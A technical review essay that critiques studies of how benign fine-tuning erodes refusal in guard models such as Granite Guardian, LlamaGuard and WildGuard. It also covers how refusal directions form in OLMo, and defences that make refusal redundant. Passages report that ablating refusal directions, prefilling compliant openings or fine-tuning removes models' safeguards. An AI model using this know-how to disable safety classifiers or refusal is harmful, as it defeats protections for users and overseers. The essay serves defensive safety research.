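A guard model is a language model that classifies text as safe or harmful. An application passes it each user request, or each answer from a chat model, and blocks whatever it flags. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of guards that IBM derived from its Granite 3.0 language models. The prompt to the guard contains the text to check and the definition of a risk, such as violence, and the guard answers "Yes" if the risk is present and "No" if it is absent. Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes the second guard as a version of Llama-3.1-8B that outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with codes for the kinds of harm it has found. The third guard, described in *WildGuard* (2024), is built on Mistral-7B and detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

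A safety classifier is built only to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, so its behaviour should depend on the internal separation of the two at least as much as a chat model's does.

### Thirty-two directions and three measures

Hossain and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of 80 prompts, half of them harmful, though only 58 were distinct because some were repeated to fill the set. At each of several layers in the starting model, they subtracted the harmful average from every harmful activation and the harmless average from every harmless one. They stacked the results into a matrix and added 32 copies of the difference between the two averages, each multiplied by five. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the matrix they account for. They call the space spanned by the top 32 directions the safety subspace,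 U.

The multiplied copies make the top direction almost exactly the difference of means. The other 31 directions come from activations with that difference removed, so they describe variation among harmful prompts and among harmless prompts. Topic and wording probably explain much of that variation. "Safety subspace" is therefore too strong a name, since the subspace mostly captures ways any two prompts can differ.

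The drift ratio compares the movement of activations inside this subspace with their total movement during fine-tuning:

drift ratio = (mean length of the change within U) / (mean length of the whole change)

The Fisher score measures separation. It resembles Cohen's d, but it uses the full activation space where d uses a single line:

Fisher score = (distance between the two averages) / (spread of harmful activations + spread of harmless activations)

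The last measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the model before and after fine-tuning. Each version has a matrix of similarities between every pair of prompts, computed from their centred activations. CKA is the cosine between the two matrices, so it is 1 if fine-tuning leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged.

### Three different outcomes

Hossain and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA matrices for three passes over 2,000 random Alpaca examples, or about 190 updates. They meant this to represent a company adapting a guard to its own field, such as medicine or law. Alpaca is an odd choice for that purpose because such a company would still train the guard to give verdicts, while Alpaca examples train a model to write helpful answers. Some of the damage may therefore come from the change of task.

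They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched the outputs for keywords. An output counted as a refusal, as compliance, or as ambiguous if it matched neither description. The table gives these rates along with the geometry at the last layer they examined:

| Guard | Fine-tuning | Refused | Complied | Ambiguous | Distance between averages | Fisher score | Drift ratio | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
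| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | Before | 85% | 0% | 15% | 12.19 | 0.68 | – | 1.00 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | After | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Before | 5% | 5% | 90% | 12.34 | 0.62 | – | 1.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | After | 15% | 10% | 75% | 9.97 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | Before | 35% | 0% | 65% | 11.03 | 0.97 | – | 1.00 |
| WildGuard | After | 5% | 5% | 90% | 7.94 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

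With 20 prompts, each one changes the refusal rate by five percentage points. LlamaGuard went from one refusal to three, which could easily be chance. WildGuard went from seven to one, which is only just significant at the 5% level. Granite went from 17 to none, a drop far too large to be chance.

In Granite, refusal and separation both disappeared. LlamaGuard's separation fell while its refusals rose slightly, and WildGuard's refusals fell while its separation, measured by Fisher score, rose from 0.97 to 1.01. The distance between WildGuard's averages for harmful and harmless prompts shrank by 28%, from 11.03 to 7.94, which Hossain and colleagues treat as erosion of the boundary. But the spread of the two groups must have shrunk even more, by about 31%, for the Fisher score to rise, so the groups were as distinct as before relative to their spread. *DataShield* (2026) likewise found that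 harmful and harmless prompts stayed clearly separable after benign fine-tuning had made a model more compliant.

The Fisher score moved the wrong way in two of the three guards, and CKA was 0.83 both for the guard that lost most of its refusals and for the one that lost none. These results make it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that CKA and the Fisher score are the most useful measures for diagnosing a guard's safety.

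### The specialization hypothesis

Hossain and colleagues explain the differences with what they call the specialization hypothesis. A guard has a single task, whereas a chat model has to balance safety against many other abilities. They suggest that training for that single task concentrates the distinction between harmful and harmless in a few highly informative directions. This makes classification efficient, but an update that disturbs those directions destroys it. On this account, Granite collapsed and the other guards survived better because Granite's safety was the most concentrated.

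The idea is plausible and resembles the argument about the model's weights in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. But testing it requires a measure of concentration from before fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues do not report one. They infer Granite's concentration from its drift ratio of 0.77, which they can only calculate after fine-tuning. This reasoning is close to circular, because they treat the large change in the subspace as evidence of concentration and then use concentration to explain the change.

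Stable rank would have been an obvious measure, but it would have to be computed from the original activations, not from the matrix that defines the paper's subspace. The 32 multiplied copies give that matrix a stable rank near 1 in any model with a reasonable gap between the averages. An ablation test on the guards before fine-tuning would be even better.

The drift ratio is also weaker evidence than it appears. It compares lengths, and the lengths of perpendicular parts do not add up to the length of the whole, so Hossain and colleagues are wrong to read 0.77 as 77% of all the change taking place in the safety subspace. A change of length 1 with a part of length 0.77 inside the subspace has a part of length 0.64 outside it. A ratio of 0.77 is still far above chance, since a random change in 2,048 dimensions would have a ratio of about 0.13. But the subspace consists largely of the directions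 along which prompts differ, so any training that reduces the differences between prompts will produce a high ratio, whether or not it affects safety in particular.

The drift ratio and the fall in distance between the averages both put the three guards in the right order, with Granite highest, then WildGuard, then LlamaGuard. The study uses six geometric measures, and three guards can be ordered in six ways, so chance alone would produce about one match.

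The Fisher scores from before fine-tuning don't predict which guard collapsed most either. They were 0.97 for WildGuard, 0.68 for Granite and 0.62 for LlamaGuard, and Granite had the worst collapse. WildGuard should have collapsed most if clean separation made refusal fragile, and LlamaGuard should have if clean separation protected refusal.

The results also don't show that guards are more fragile than chat models. Hossain and colleagues contrast Granite's loss of 85 points with a loss of about 55 that they attribute to Qi and colleagues' experiments on general-purpose models. But WildGuard lost only 30 points and LlamaGuard lost none, so two of the three guards lost less than the general-purpose models. The comparison also mixes measures, since Qi and colleagues counted harmful answers, not refusals. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, they found increases in harmful answers much smaller than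 55 points.

### Granite may have broken altogether

All 20 of Granite's outputs were ambiguous, and Hossain and colleagues describe such outputs as off-topic and incoherent. They interpret this as the collapse of the safety representation. A simpler reading is that the model stopped working, because a working guard that could no longer distinguish harmful from harmless prompts should still produce something recognizable, such as "No" to every prompt or a helpful answer to a harmful request.

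The geometric measurements are consistent with this. The averages of the harmful and harmless activations matched to two decimal places, and CKA was 0.00. A CKA of zero is surprisingly hard to reach with 64 prompts, the number Hossain and colleagues used. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two random activations are close to perpendicular, so two unrelated sets of them produce similarity matrices with much the same pattern, large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. For 64 prompts in 2,048 dimensions, their CKA would be about 0.97. Real activations vary less evenly, so the CKA for unrelated models would be lower, but it should still be well above zero.

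The easiest way to get 0.00 is for the fine-tuned model to produce the same activation for every prompt. Its activations then no longer distinguish prompts by topic, such as fraud or baking, or by whether they are harmful.

A numerical fault could have caused this. In low-precision arithmetic, a number can grow too large for the computer to store, which makes every later calculation that uses it meaningless. The training was gentle. At a learning rate of 0.00002, 190 updates would move each number in the LoRA matrices by roughly 0.004 at most. The same settings left the other two guards with a CKA of 0.83. In the chart of drift by layer, the fine-tuned Granite has a value only at the last of four layers, while a LlamaGuard model has values at all four. This evidence doesn't prove a fault, but it is enough reason to repeat the run before building a theory on the result. Hossain and colleagues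 also don't report testing Granite's general ability after fine-tuning. Such a test would have shown whether the loss was specific to safety.

The high CKA values need careful interpretation for the same reason. Lee and colleagues, who used CKA to compare model families, checked their values against a baseline with shuffled prompts. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell how much similarity a CKA of 0.83 represents.

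### Looking for refusals in a classifier's output

Before any fine-tuning, LlamaGuard refused one of 20 harmful prompts, and 18 of its outputs were ambiguous. Yet Meta reports that the same model flags 94.3% of unsafe English prompts in an internal test. Both results could be correct if the keyword search looked for phrases like "I cannot help". According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the correct output for a harmful prompt is the word "unsafe" and a line of category codes, which such a search would count as ambiguous. The rise from one refusal to three might mean only that fine-tuning on Alpaca had made LlamaGuard write in sentences.

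Granite's 85% is puzzling for the opposite reason, since a model that answers "Yes" or "No" should hardly ever produce a refusal phrase. Hossain and colleagues publish neither their keywords nor their prompt format. They may have sent the harmful requests without the guard's usual template, and Granite may then have responded like the language model it is built on. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 3.1 2B* (2024), the model card for the next version, warns that use outside the template may lead to unexpected outputs. Its sample code labels anything other than "Yes" or "No" as "Failed". If this is what happened, the experiment measured chat behaviour left over from the underlying model and has little bearing on whether the guards could still detect harm.

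Guards allow a much better test, one that doesn't rely on keywords. Meta uses the probability of the first output token to score how unsafe a text is, and the probabilities of Granite's "Yes" and "No" can be used the same way. One could then calculate an AUROC for the guard's verdicts before and after fine-tuning.

For WildGuard, Hossain and colleagues added a larger behavioural test, using prompts from four public safety test sets and LlamaGuard-3-8B to judge the outputs. The share of harmful outputs rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, with increases in 11 of 22 categories of harm and decreases in two. This is better evidence of damage than 20 keyword searches, though it still measures what WildGuard writes when used as a chat model. The researchers also relied on LlamaGuard to recognize harm in this test, even though it almost never reacted to harmful prompts by the keyword count.

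### A penalty on movement

The most interesting part of the study for the question of cause is an intervention. As in other methods that hold a refusal direction in place during fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss when activations move. Theirs applies to movement within the 32-dimensional subspace:

penalty = average over prompts of Σ ‖F ⊙ Uᵀ(h − h₀)‖²

h₀ is a prompt's activation in the starting model, and h is its activation during training. Uᵀ gives the change from h₀ to h along each of the 32 directions, F weights each one separately, and the sum runs over the chosen layers. The training loss is the loss on Alpaca plus λ times this penalty.

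Hossain and colleagues describe the weights in F as Fisher information, which is different from the Fisher score. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* uses Fisher information in its standard sense, calculated from the gradients of the model's output probabilities, to measure how much the output changes when the model's weights move in a given direction. Hossain and colleagues instead use the average squared activation along each direction, which measures the size of the activation but not its effect on the output. Suppose activations are typically 10 along a direction that has no effect on the verdict, and 1 along a direction that decides it. The weights in F are then in the ratio 100 to 1, and because the penalty squares them, it resists movement along the irrelevant direction 10,000 times as strongly.

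λ is supposed to adapt, rising when the Alpaca task and the penalty pull the model in conflicting directions. It starts at 0.1 and can change by at most 2.5% every 20 updates. Over 190 updates it could rise to no more than 0.125, so in practice it was nearly constant. The introduction to the study promises ablations that isolate the effect of each component, but the results include none.

The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning under the penalty. Drift is the average length of the movement within the subspace.

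| Guard | Refused, starting model | Refused, no penalty | Refused, with penalty | Drift, no penalty | Drift, with penalty | Fisher score, with penalty | CKA, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 75% | 48.64 | 30.44 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% | 15% | 25% | 45.99 | 38.00 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% | 17.21 | 17.17 | 1.08 | 0.86 |

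With the penalty, Granite kept 15 of its 17 refusals. The penalty clearly helped, but not necessarily because it held the safety directions in place. If ordinary fine-tuning broke the whole model, anything that kept its activations near their starting values would have preserved refusal too. The penalty also adds harmful prompts to the training, and the unpenalized run had none. Holding 32 random directions in place, or applying the penalty only to harmless prompts, would help separate these explanations.

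Granite's restored geometry adds little evidence, because the penalty acts on the same 80 prompts that Hossain and colleagues use to measure the geometry. The size of the restoration is also uncertain. In the table, the distance between the averages returns to 11.36, or 93% of its original value. In the plot of the same layer, it falls from 20.39 to 0.04 and recovers to only 2.80, or 14% of its original value.

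WildGuard's results are the hardest to reconcile with Hossain and colleagues' account. With the penalty, its share of harmful outputs on the four public test sets fell to 3.6%, below the starting model's 9.2%. Hossain and colleagues credit the penalty with sharpening the boundary between harmful and harmless. But the penalty is smallest when the activations don't move, so it does not directly train the model to become safer than it was. It also barely reduced the drift in WildGuard's last-layer activations, from 17.21 to 17.17. Since 80% of the penalized model's outputs in the keyword test were ambiguous, the model may have produced fewer harmful answers partly because it produced fewer usable answers of any kind.

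## OLMo: where the separation comes from and why refusal is low-dimensional

Hossain and colleagues suggested that training for a single task concentrates a guard's safety in a few directions, but they examined only finished guards. To see when separation and low dimensionality appear, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. Most developers release only the final weights, but the Allen Institute for AI also releases checkpoints of its OLMo models. One study used them to find out when harmful and harmless prompts become separable, and another to explain why refusal depends on so few directions.

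### Separation in a model with random weights

In a report posted on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace probed 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The first has random weights, and the next 34 come from successive stages of pretraining. The last four are the finished pretrained model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the model after direct preference optimization (DPO), and the released Instruct model.

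The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a public collection sorted by type of harm, and covered seven categories, including violence, financial crime and privacy violation. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca. For each category and checkpoint, Maruyama and Pace computed a difference of means at layer 15 from 1,000 prompts of each kind and used it as a probe on about 150 new prompts of each kind.

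In an earlier draft, Maruyama and Pace reported that the probe's AUROC was about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including those near initialisation, and stayed close to the maximum throughout training. A model with random weights has learned nothing about harm, but it gives each token its own random vector. Prompts with words like "steal" and "kill" therefore produce different average activations from prompts with words like "summarize" and "list", and the probe can sort them by vocabulary alone. A probe for truthfulness, trained on other data, did not start near the maximum, so the harm probe's early success probably comes from these particular prompt sets.

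To reduce the effect of vocabulary, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words with the same meaning. At early checkpoints, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories. For violence and privacy it stayed near the maximum even with random weights, so some cue other than meaning must have survived the rewriting. That cue may be length or punctuation, because the rewriting model was told to match the original set in both for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. After supervised fine-tuning, AUROC was high on the reworded prompts too, which suggests that the trained model represents more than vocabulary.

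A stricter test used prompts from an earlier probing study, which had paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that had the same sentence structure. For example, "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" might be paired with "How do I groom my neighbour's dog?" On these pairs, AUROC was roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with random weights and rose during training, as one would expect if the model gradually learned to recognize harm. When the harmless prompts were also paraphrased to have a different sentence structure, AUROC was again high early on.

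Maruyama and Pace also computed the direction 20 times with random labels on the training prompts. AUROC averaged 0.51, about chance, but individual runs varied much more at late checkpoints. A random split usually leaves slightly more harmful prompts in one group than in the other. When harmful and harmless prompts lie far apart, this excess can determine the direction and make the AUROC very high or very low.

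A near-perfect AUROC is therefore a poor predictor of fragility, since even a random network that has never refused anything can produce one. Other studies that compare a safety test set with Alpaca or a similar instruction set have the same problem, because part of the separation they measure probably comes from differences in wording. Lee and colleagues' results are less vulnerable than most, because contrastive PCA should penalize many of these differences.

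### From separating prompts to controlling refusal

Cohen's d rises when the spread within the harmful and harmless groups shrinks, so it can grow simply because general training makes all activations more compact. Early in pretraining, this spread shrank by orders of magnitude. A difference in d between two released models might therefore reflect their pretraining and have nothing to do with safety.

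The direction of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts changed most during supervised fine-tuning, then stayed nearly the same through DPO and the final model. Yet directions from about step 80,000 of pretraining onwards still separated the prompts well when applied after safety training. This is possible because AUROC can stay high despite a large change in direction when the separation is wide. For example, if the two averages are 10 standard deviations apart and the spread is equal in every direction, a probe pointing 60 degrees away from the line between them still has a d of 5 and an AUROC above 0.999.

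Maruyama and Pace tested which directions affect refusal by taking directions from six checkpoints and adding or subtracting them in the Instruct model. The model normally refused about 31% of the test questions, which were a balanced mix of harmful and harmless ones. Directions from the earliest checkpoints either made its output incoherent or had no reliable effect. Directions from about step 100,000 onward changed refusal modestly and predictably, and those from after supervised fine-tuning had strong effects even in small amounts. Adding a direction could push refusal close to 100%, but subtracting it reduced refusal only modestly.

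Pretraining thus seems to produce a usable distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, and safety training then makes refusal much more sensitive to it. The weak effect of subtraction suggests that refusal also depends on something else, at least in this model.

The seven categories did not merge into one direction either. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs stayed close together throughout training, while privacy remained apart. Much of this arrangement was already present with random weights, so it is poor evidence of how many kinds of harm the model distinguishes.

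### A refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied OLMo 2 1B, a smaller model with 16 layers and 2,048-dimensional activations. Labunets compared five released versions: the pretrained model, the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a first round of reinforcement learning, and the final Instruct model. For each version, Labunets computed a difference of means at every layer and used ablation to test its effect on 60 AdvBench prompts.

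Ablation made almost no difference to the pretrained model, but this result is less informative because the model rarely refused to begin with. All four later versions refused nearly every prompt, and ablation reduced their refusals, so a direction that controls refusal exists by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Labunets leaves open whether the pretrained model has some other mechanism for refusal.

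Among the four later versions, ablation removed far fewer refusals after supervised fine-tuning than after DPO and the later stages. Yet all four had almost the same refusal direction, and their stable ranks and the distances between their averages were also similar. These measures would not have predicted the large difference in the effect of ablation. That is a bad sign for using them to predict the effect of fine-tuning, which changes a model in less controlled ways than ablation does.

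Labunets measured dimensionality by subtracting the average harmless activation from each harmful activation and computing the stable rank of the resulting matrix. The stable rank was about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60, across seven prompt sets of 60 prompts each.

These values are not comparable with the 1.6 and 8.3 calculated from Jain and colleagues' figures, which describe variation around each group's own average. Labunets's matrix also contains the gap between the harmful and harmless averages, and every row shares that gap. If D is the distance between the averages and V is the total variance of the harmful activations around their own average, then

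stable rank ≤ 1 + V/D²

Suppose D is 10, and the harmful activations vary equally along 20 perpendicular directions, including the direction of the gap, with a variance of 5 along each. V is then 100. The stable rank is (100 + 100)/(100 + 5), or about 1.9, although it would be 20 without the gap. Doubling the gap lowers the stable rank to about 1.2. A value near 1 can therefore mean that harmful prompts lie far from harmless ones, even if they vary along many directions. Because the stable rank depends on both separation and dimensionality, we cannot use it to determine which of the two makes refusal fragile.

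### How repeated openings concentrate the gradient

Labunets's explanation for low-dimensional refusal starts with the first word of the refusals in the training data. In supervised refusal training, the model learns to follow a harmful prompt with a refusal. The loss on the refusal's first token t is −log p(t), where p(t) is the probability that the model gives to that token. The model calculates these probabilities from its last-layer activation and an output vector w for each token in its vocabulary. The gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

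gradient = (average of all output vectors, weighted by their probabilities) − w(t)

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards w(t). If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activation for every harmful prompt towards the output vector for "I", whether the request concerns malware or fraud.

Labunets makes this precise with a matrix of training targets. It has a row for each example and a column for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 marking the token that starts the example's refusal and 0 everywhere else. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns are perpendicular, and the squared singular values are just the number of times each token appears. They add up to the number of examples, N, and the largest is the count of the commonest token. Therefore

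stable rank = N / (count of the commonest first token) = 1 / (frequency of the commonest first token)

For 80 refusals, the formula gives:

| First tokens | Count of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 80 | 1 |
| Two, used equally often | 40 | 2 |
| Half the same, the other 40 all different | 40 | 2 |
| Sixteen, used equally often | 5 | 16 |

Adding rare refusal openings barely helps while one opening remains common. This matters for real safety training, where a large share of refusals may start with "I".

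The formula describes the targets, but the gradient also depends on the model's predictions and passes back through the layers. To test this, Labunets kept the model and 80 harmful prompts fixed and paired the prompts with short refusals that had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of first tokens. At the last layer, this rise soon levelled off because the model's predictions stayed the same. In all nine settings, the stable rank roughly doubled as the gradients passed back from layer 15 to layer 7.

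A theorem in the same work shows that if the gradients of all examples pass through the same linear map, the stable rank can grow or shrink between layers by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest. Labunets fitted an approximate map to the gradients and found a κ of 15.4, which would allow a 238-fold change. The measured change was only a doubling, so the measurement is much more informative than the limit.

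Labunets tested whether these gradients could produce the refusal direction by applying one tiny training step to the Instruct model for each prompt, measuring how the prompt's activation moved, and then restoring the weights. Training steps towards a refusal moved the layer 7 activations along the refusal direction on average. Steps towards harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way.

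The match was only partial. The theory predicts that the average movement and the refusal direction lie on the same line, but the main axis of movement, which was almost the same as the average, had a mean cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction (about 56 degrees). The experiment also started from a model that already refused. Making such a model slightly more likely to refuse should move its activations along whatever direction already controls refusal, wherever that direction came from. Taking the same steps from the pretrained model would be a better test of the direction's origin.

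The theory also covers only supervised training and the first token of each refusal. DPO and reinforcement learning use different objectives, and ablation became much more effective in OLMo after DPO. Repeated openings may explain how a refusal direction first forms, but they do not explain this later increase in ablation's effect.

### Varied openings and ablation of one direction

If repeated openings concentrate refusal, varied ones should spread it out and make ablating a single direction less effective. Labunets first looked for this pattern without training the model, using WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful prompts with written responses. Labunets assembled nine groups of 80 prompts that the model refused. The written responses in each group had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. Groups with more openings had higher stable ranks. For these groups, ablation caused a smaller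 rise in harmful answers but nearly as large a drop in refusals.

We can infer little about training from this result, because the model was the same for every group and its own refusals varied much less than the written responses. Prompts whose responses begin differently are probably more varied themselves. That alone could raise the stable rank and make one direction fit the group less well.

Labunets tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning separate copies of the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions. The training refusals for each copy had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, in equal numbers. To compare the copies at similar refusal rates, Labunets used the first checkpoint of each that refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had higher stable ranks, mostly in the middle and later layers, and ablation removed fewer of their refusals.

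Labunets also followed two of the copies throughout training. The effect of ablation peaked when the refusal rate first reached its maximum, then weakened with further training. At its peak, ablation lowered the refusal rate by 55 percentage points with 8 openings and by 37.5 with 16, or 22 and 15 fewer refusals on 40 questions. The effect therefore depends heavily on when it is measured, and matching the copies by refusal rate may not fully correct for this.

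This comparison is the best evidence that varied openings make refusal less dependent on one direction, because only the refusals changed and the questions stayed the same. But OLMo already had a refusal direction before this training. A copy that learned one familiar opening could have reused it, while a copy that learned 16 openings may have needed something new for the unfamiliar ones. Training another copy on a single unfamiliar opening would show whether the benefit comes from variety or unfamiliarity. Labunets also tested each direction on the same questions used to compute it, so the effect on new questions is unknown.

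### Resistance to ablation is a different property

Labunets did not test whether the copies with varied openings resist later fine-tuning. Ablation removes one fixed direction, while fine-tuning can change any trained weight in whatever way lowers the loss. The first-token argument also gives a reason to doubt that varied openings would help. Training on ordinary answers raises the probability of the words that start those answers. Because probabilities add up to one, the combined probability of the refusal openings must fall, whether there is one or sixteen.

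Another reason for caution is that refusal may have a different structure in larger models. OLMo 2 1B has one billion parameters, a third as many as the smallest model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned.

More direct evidence comes from *HARC* (2026), which tests a defence that changes a low-dimensional region of activation space associated with harmfulness and refusal. Fine-tuning a defended Llama-3.1-8B on harmful data removed the protection within about 160 examples, roughly as quickly as it removed ordinary supervised safety training. Another defence, which alters the whole activation at two layers, lasted for about 400 examples. *HARC* attributes the difference to the small size of the region its own defence changes, because an attacker has to disturb only that region.

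This supports the small-target view, but the two defences differ in more than the number of dimensions they affect, and the comparison uses one model. The harmful examples also came from the data used to find HARC's directions, which may have made its changes easier to undo.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, train a model to refuse through several directions. In each of up to ten rounds, they find a direction that controls refusal, then train the model to keep refusing harmful prompts while that direction and all the earlier ones are disabled. To keep the model from refusing everything, they also train it to stay close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

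The method produced redundant refusal in Llama-3-8B. Disabling all ten directions raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a comparison model in which they disabled only the latest direction in each round. This model also acquired several directions that could cause refusal, but disabling all ten raised its share of harmful answers from 0% to 97%. Having several refusal directions is therefore not enough for redundancy, because the model must also be able to refuse with one direction when the others are missing.

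The redundancy gave only partial protection. When Coalson and Hong searched the defended Llama for a new refusal direction and ablated it, the model gave harmful answers on 17% of prompts, compared with 93% for the original model. The defended Llama also gave harmful answers on 83.5–87.5% of prompts when the first few words of a compliant answer were already in place. Its refusal therefore still depended heavily on how its answer began, even though it withstood the loss of ten refusal directions.

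Coalson and Hong tested their models against jailbreaks, encoded prompts, and the ablation of directions and neurons, but they did not fine-tune the defended models. They used LoRA only to install the defence, and it worked about as well as training all the weights. If one LoRA update can build redundant refusal, another might remove it. But their update had a rank of 128, much higher than the rank of 8 that Lee and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues used for fine-tuning, so a typical small update might do less damage.

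### What "the dimension of refusal" counts

Researchers who report different numbers of dimensions for refusal are often counting different things. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, count the minimum number of directions needed to control a behaviour. Adding the directions to activations must produce the behaviour, removing them must suppress it, and the answers must stay coherent. Using more directions should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it.

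They tested sets of 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in both models. They then tested what they call general refusal by instructing the models to refuse every request and asking ordinary questions. Even five directions did not reliably control this kind of refusal. Removing them left Llama's refusals largely in place, and in Qwen it reduced refusals but also damaged the text. The directions for safety refusal also had little effect on general refusal. Similarly, Joad and colleagues found that models without their safety direction still refused some other kinds of request.

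These results do not prove that general refusal has more than five dimensions. Wang and colleagues found the safety directions by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, but for general refusal they compared refusing and compliant answers to the same question. Comparing answers may have produced directions that describe the wording of a refusal and have little to do with the decision to refuse.

The method used to find directions mattered even for safety refusal. Wang and colleagues tried three methods. All three worked in Qwen, but PCA did not give effective control in Llama, while the other two did. PCA subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts before computing directions of variation, so it can miss that difference. The other two methods keep it.

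Wollschläger and colleagues count how many directions can control refusal, which may be more than the number needed. Their cones consist of all the mixtures

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions and none of the weights λ is negative. Since every mixture should control refusal by itself, a model can have a five-dimensional cone and still need only one direction under Wang and colleagues' definition.

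The size of a cone depends on how strong an effect each direction must have. As Wollschläger and colleagues added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled from the cone had weak effects. This happened more slowly in larger Qwen models, perhaps because their activations have more room for perpendicular directions. In Gemma 2 2B, going beyond four dimensions gave no further benefit. If larger models generally support larger cones, the number of dimensions found in OLMo 2 1B may be too low for them.

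Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms either. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, activations in later layers also aligned less with the difference of means, because the layers in between had mixed the two. They therefore define independence by the effects of ablation, not by the angle between directions. Each further independent direction they found tended to have a weaker effect on refusal.

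| Source | What it measures | Result for safety refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Fewest directions needed to control refusal | 1 in both models |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Perpendicular directions whose mixtures all control refusal | Up to 5 |
| Labunets | Stable rank of harmful activations relative to the harmless average | About 1 to 3 in OLMo 2 1B |

The number of directions that must be disabled together before a model stops refusing may be more relevant to fine-tuning. In most of the ordinary chat models that researchers have tested, disabling one direction removes much of the refusal. Disabling ten did not stop Coalson and Hong's defended Llama from refusing, but it did stop their comparison model. The two models share an origin and training data, and both refuse nearly all plain harmful requests before ablation. Fine-tuning both on the same harmless examples would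 show whether refusal lasts longer when more directions support it, and the result would have far fewer competing explanations than a comparison between unrelated models.

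## How the refusal direction turns during instruction tuning

In OLMo, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts changed direction most during supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a finished chat model continues the same kind of training, so it might turn the refusal direction again. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that the refusal direction turned during fine-tuning in all three models tested. When training penalized movement along the original direction, the models kept much of the refusal that ordinary fine-tuning removed. This is better evidence of a cause than a before-and-after comparison, although the penalty doesn't hold the direction itself in place.

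### Re-estimating the direction at each checkpoint

Du and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B with rank-8 LoRA for ten epochs (passes over the data). The training data was 6,659 worked reasoning problems from UltraInteract and 10,000 Alpaca examples, none of which were meant to be harmful.

At each checkpoint, they recorded activations on harmful and harmless prompts again, at the last token, and computed a new difference of means for every layer. They compared the new vector rₜ with the starting model's vector r₀ at the same layer:

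cos θ = (r₀ · rₜ) / (‖r₀‖ ‖rₜ‖)

A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, 0.7 to 46 degrees and 0.5 to 60 degrees. Cosines close to 1 can make a turn look smaller than it is, since even 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees.

Du and colleagues plot the cosines by layer and epoch but don't list the values, so the pattern of turning is clearer than its size. In all three models, the direction turned most sharply in the first epoch and more slowly after that. In the two Llama models, it turned further in deeper layers. In Qwen2, it turned most in the middle layers, though it also turned a lot in the deep layers. Du and colleagues suggest that the early turn is sharp because the high initial training loss produces large updates.

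Refusal may already have failed by the first plotted checkpoint, because one epoch covers 16,659 examples and most of the models that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned had lost nearly all their refusal after ten examples. Du and colleagues don't report safety at each epoch alongside the cosines, so we can't tell whether the direction turns before or after refusal weakens.

The cosine also doesn't measure length. If fine-tuning halved the gap between harmful and harmless prompts without changing its direction, the cosine would stay at 1, even though many harmful prompts might now fall below the threshold for refusal.

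### How much of the turn could be noise

Two estimates of the refusal direction from the same model will differ if they come from different prompts. Let D be the true distance between the harmful and harmless averages, and V₁ and V₂ the total variances of the two groups. With n prompts of each kind, the expected cosine between two independent estimates is roughly

D² / (D² + (V₁ + V₂)/n)

Suppose the gap D is 10, both variances are 100, and n is 20. The cosine between the two estimates is 100/110, or 0.91, so they differ by about 25 degrees even though the model hasn't changed. If fine-tuning then halves D without changing the variances, the cosine between two estimates from the fine-tuned model is 25/35, or 0.71, which is about 44 degrees. A smaller gap can therefore make the direction appear to turn when it hasn't.

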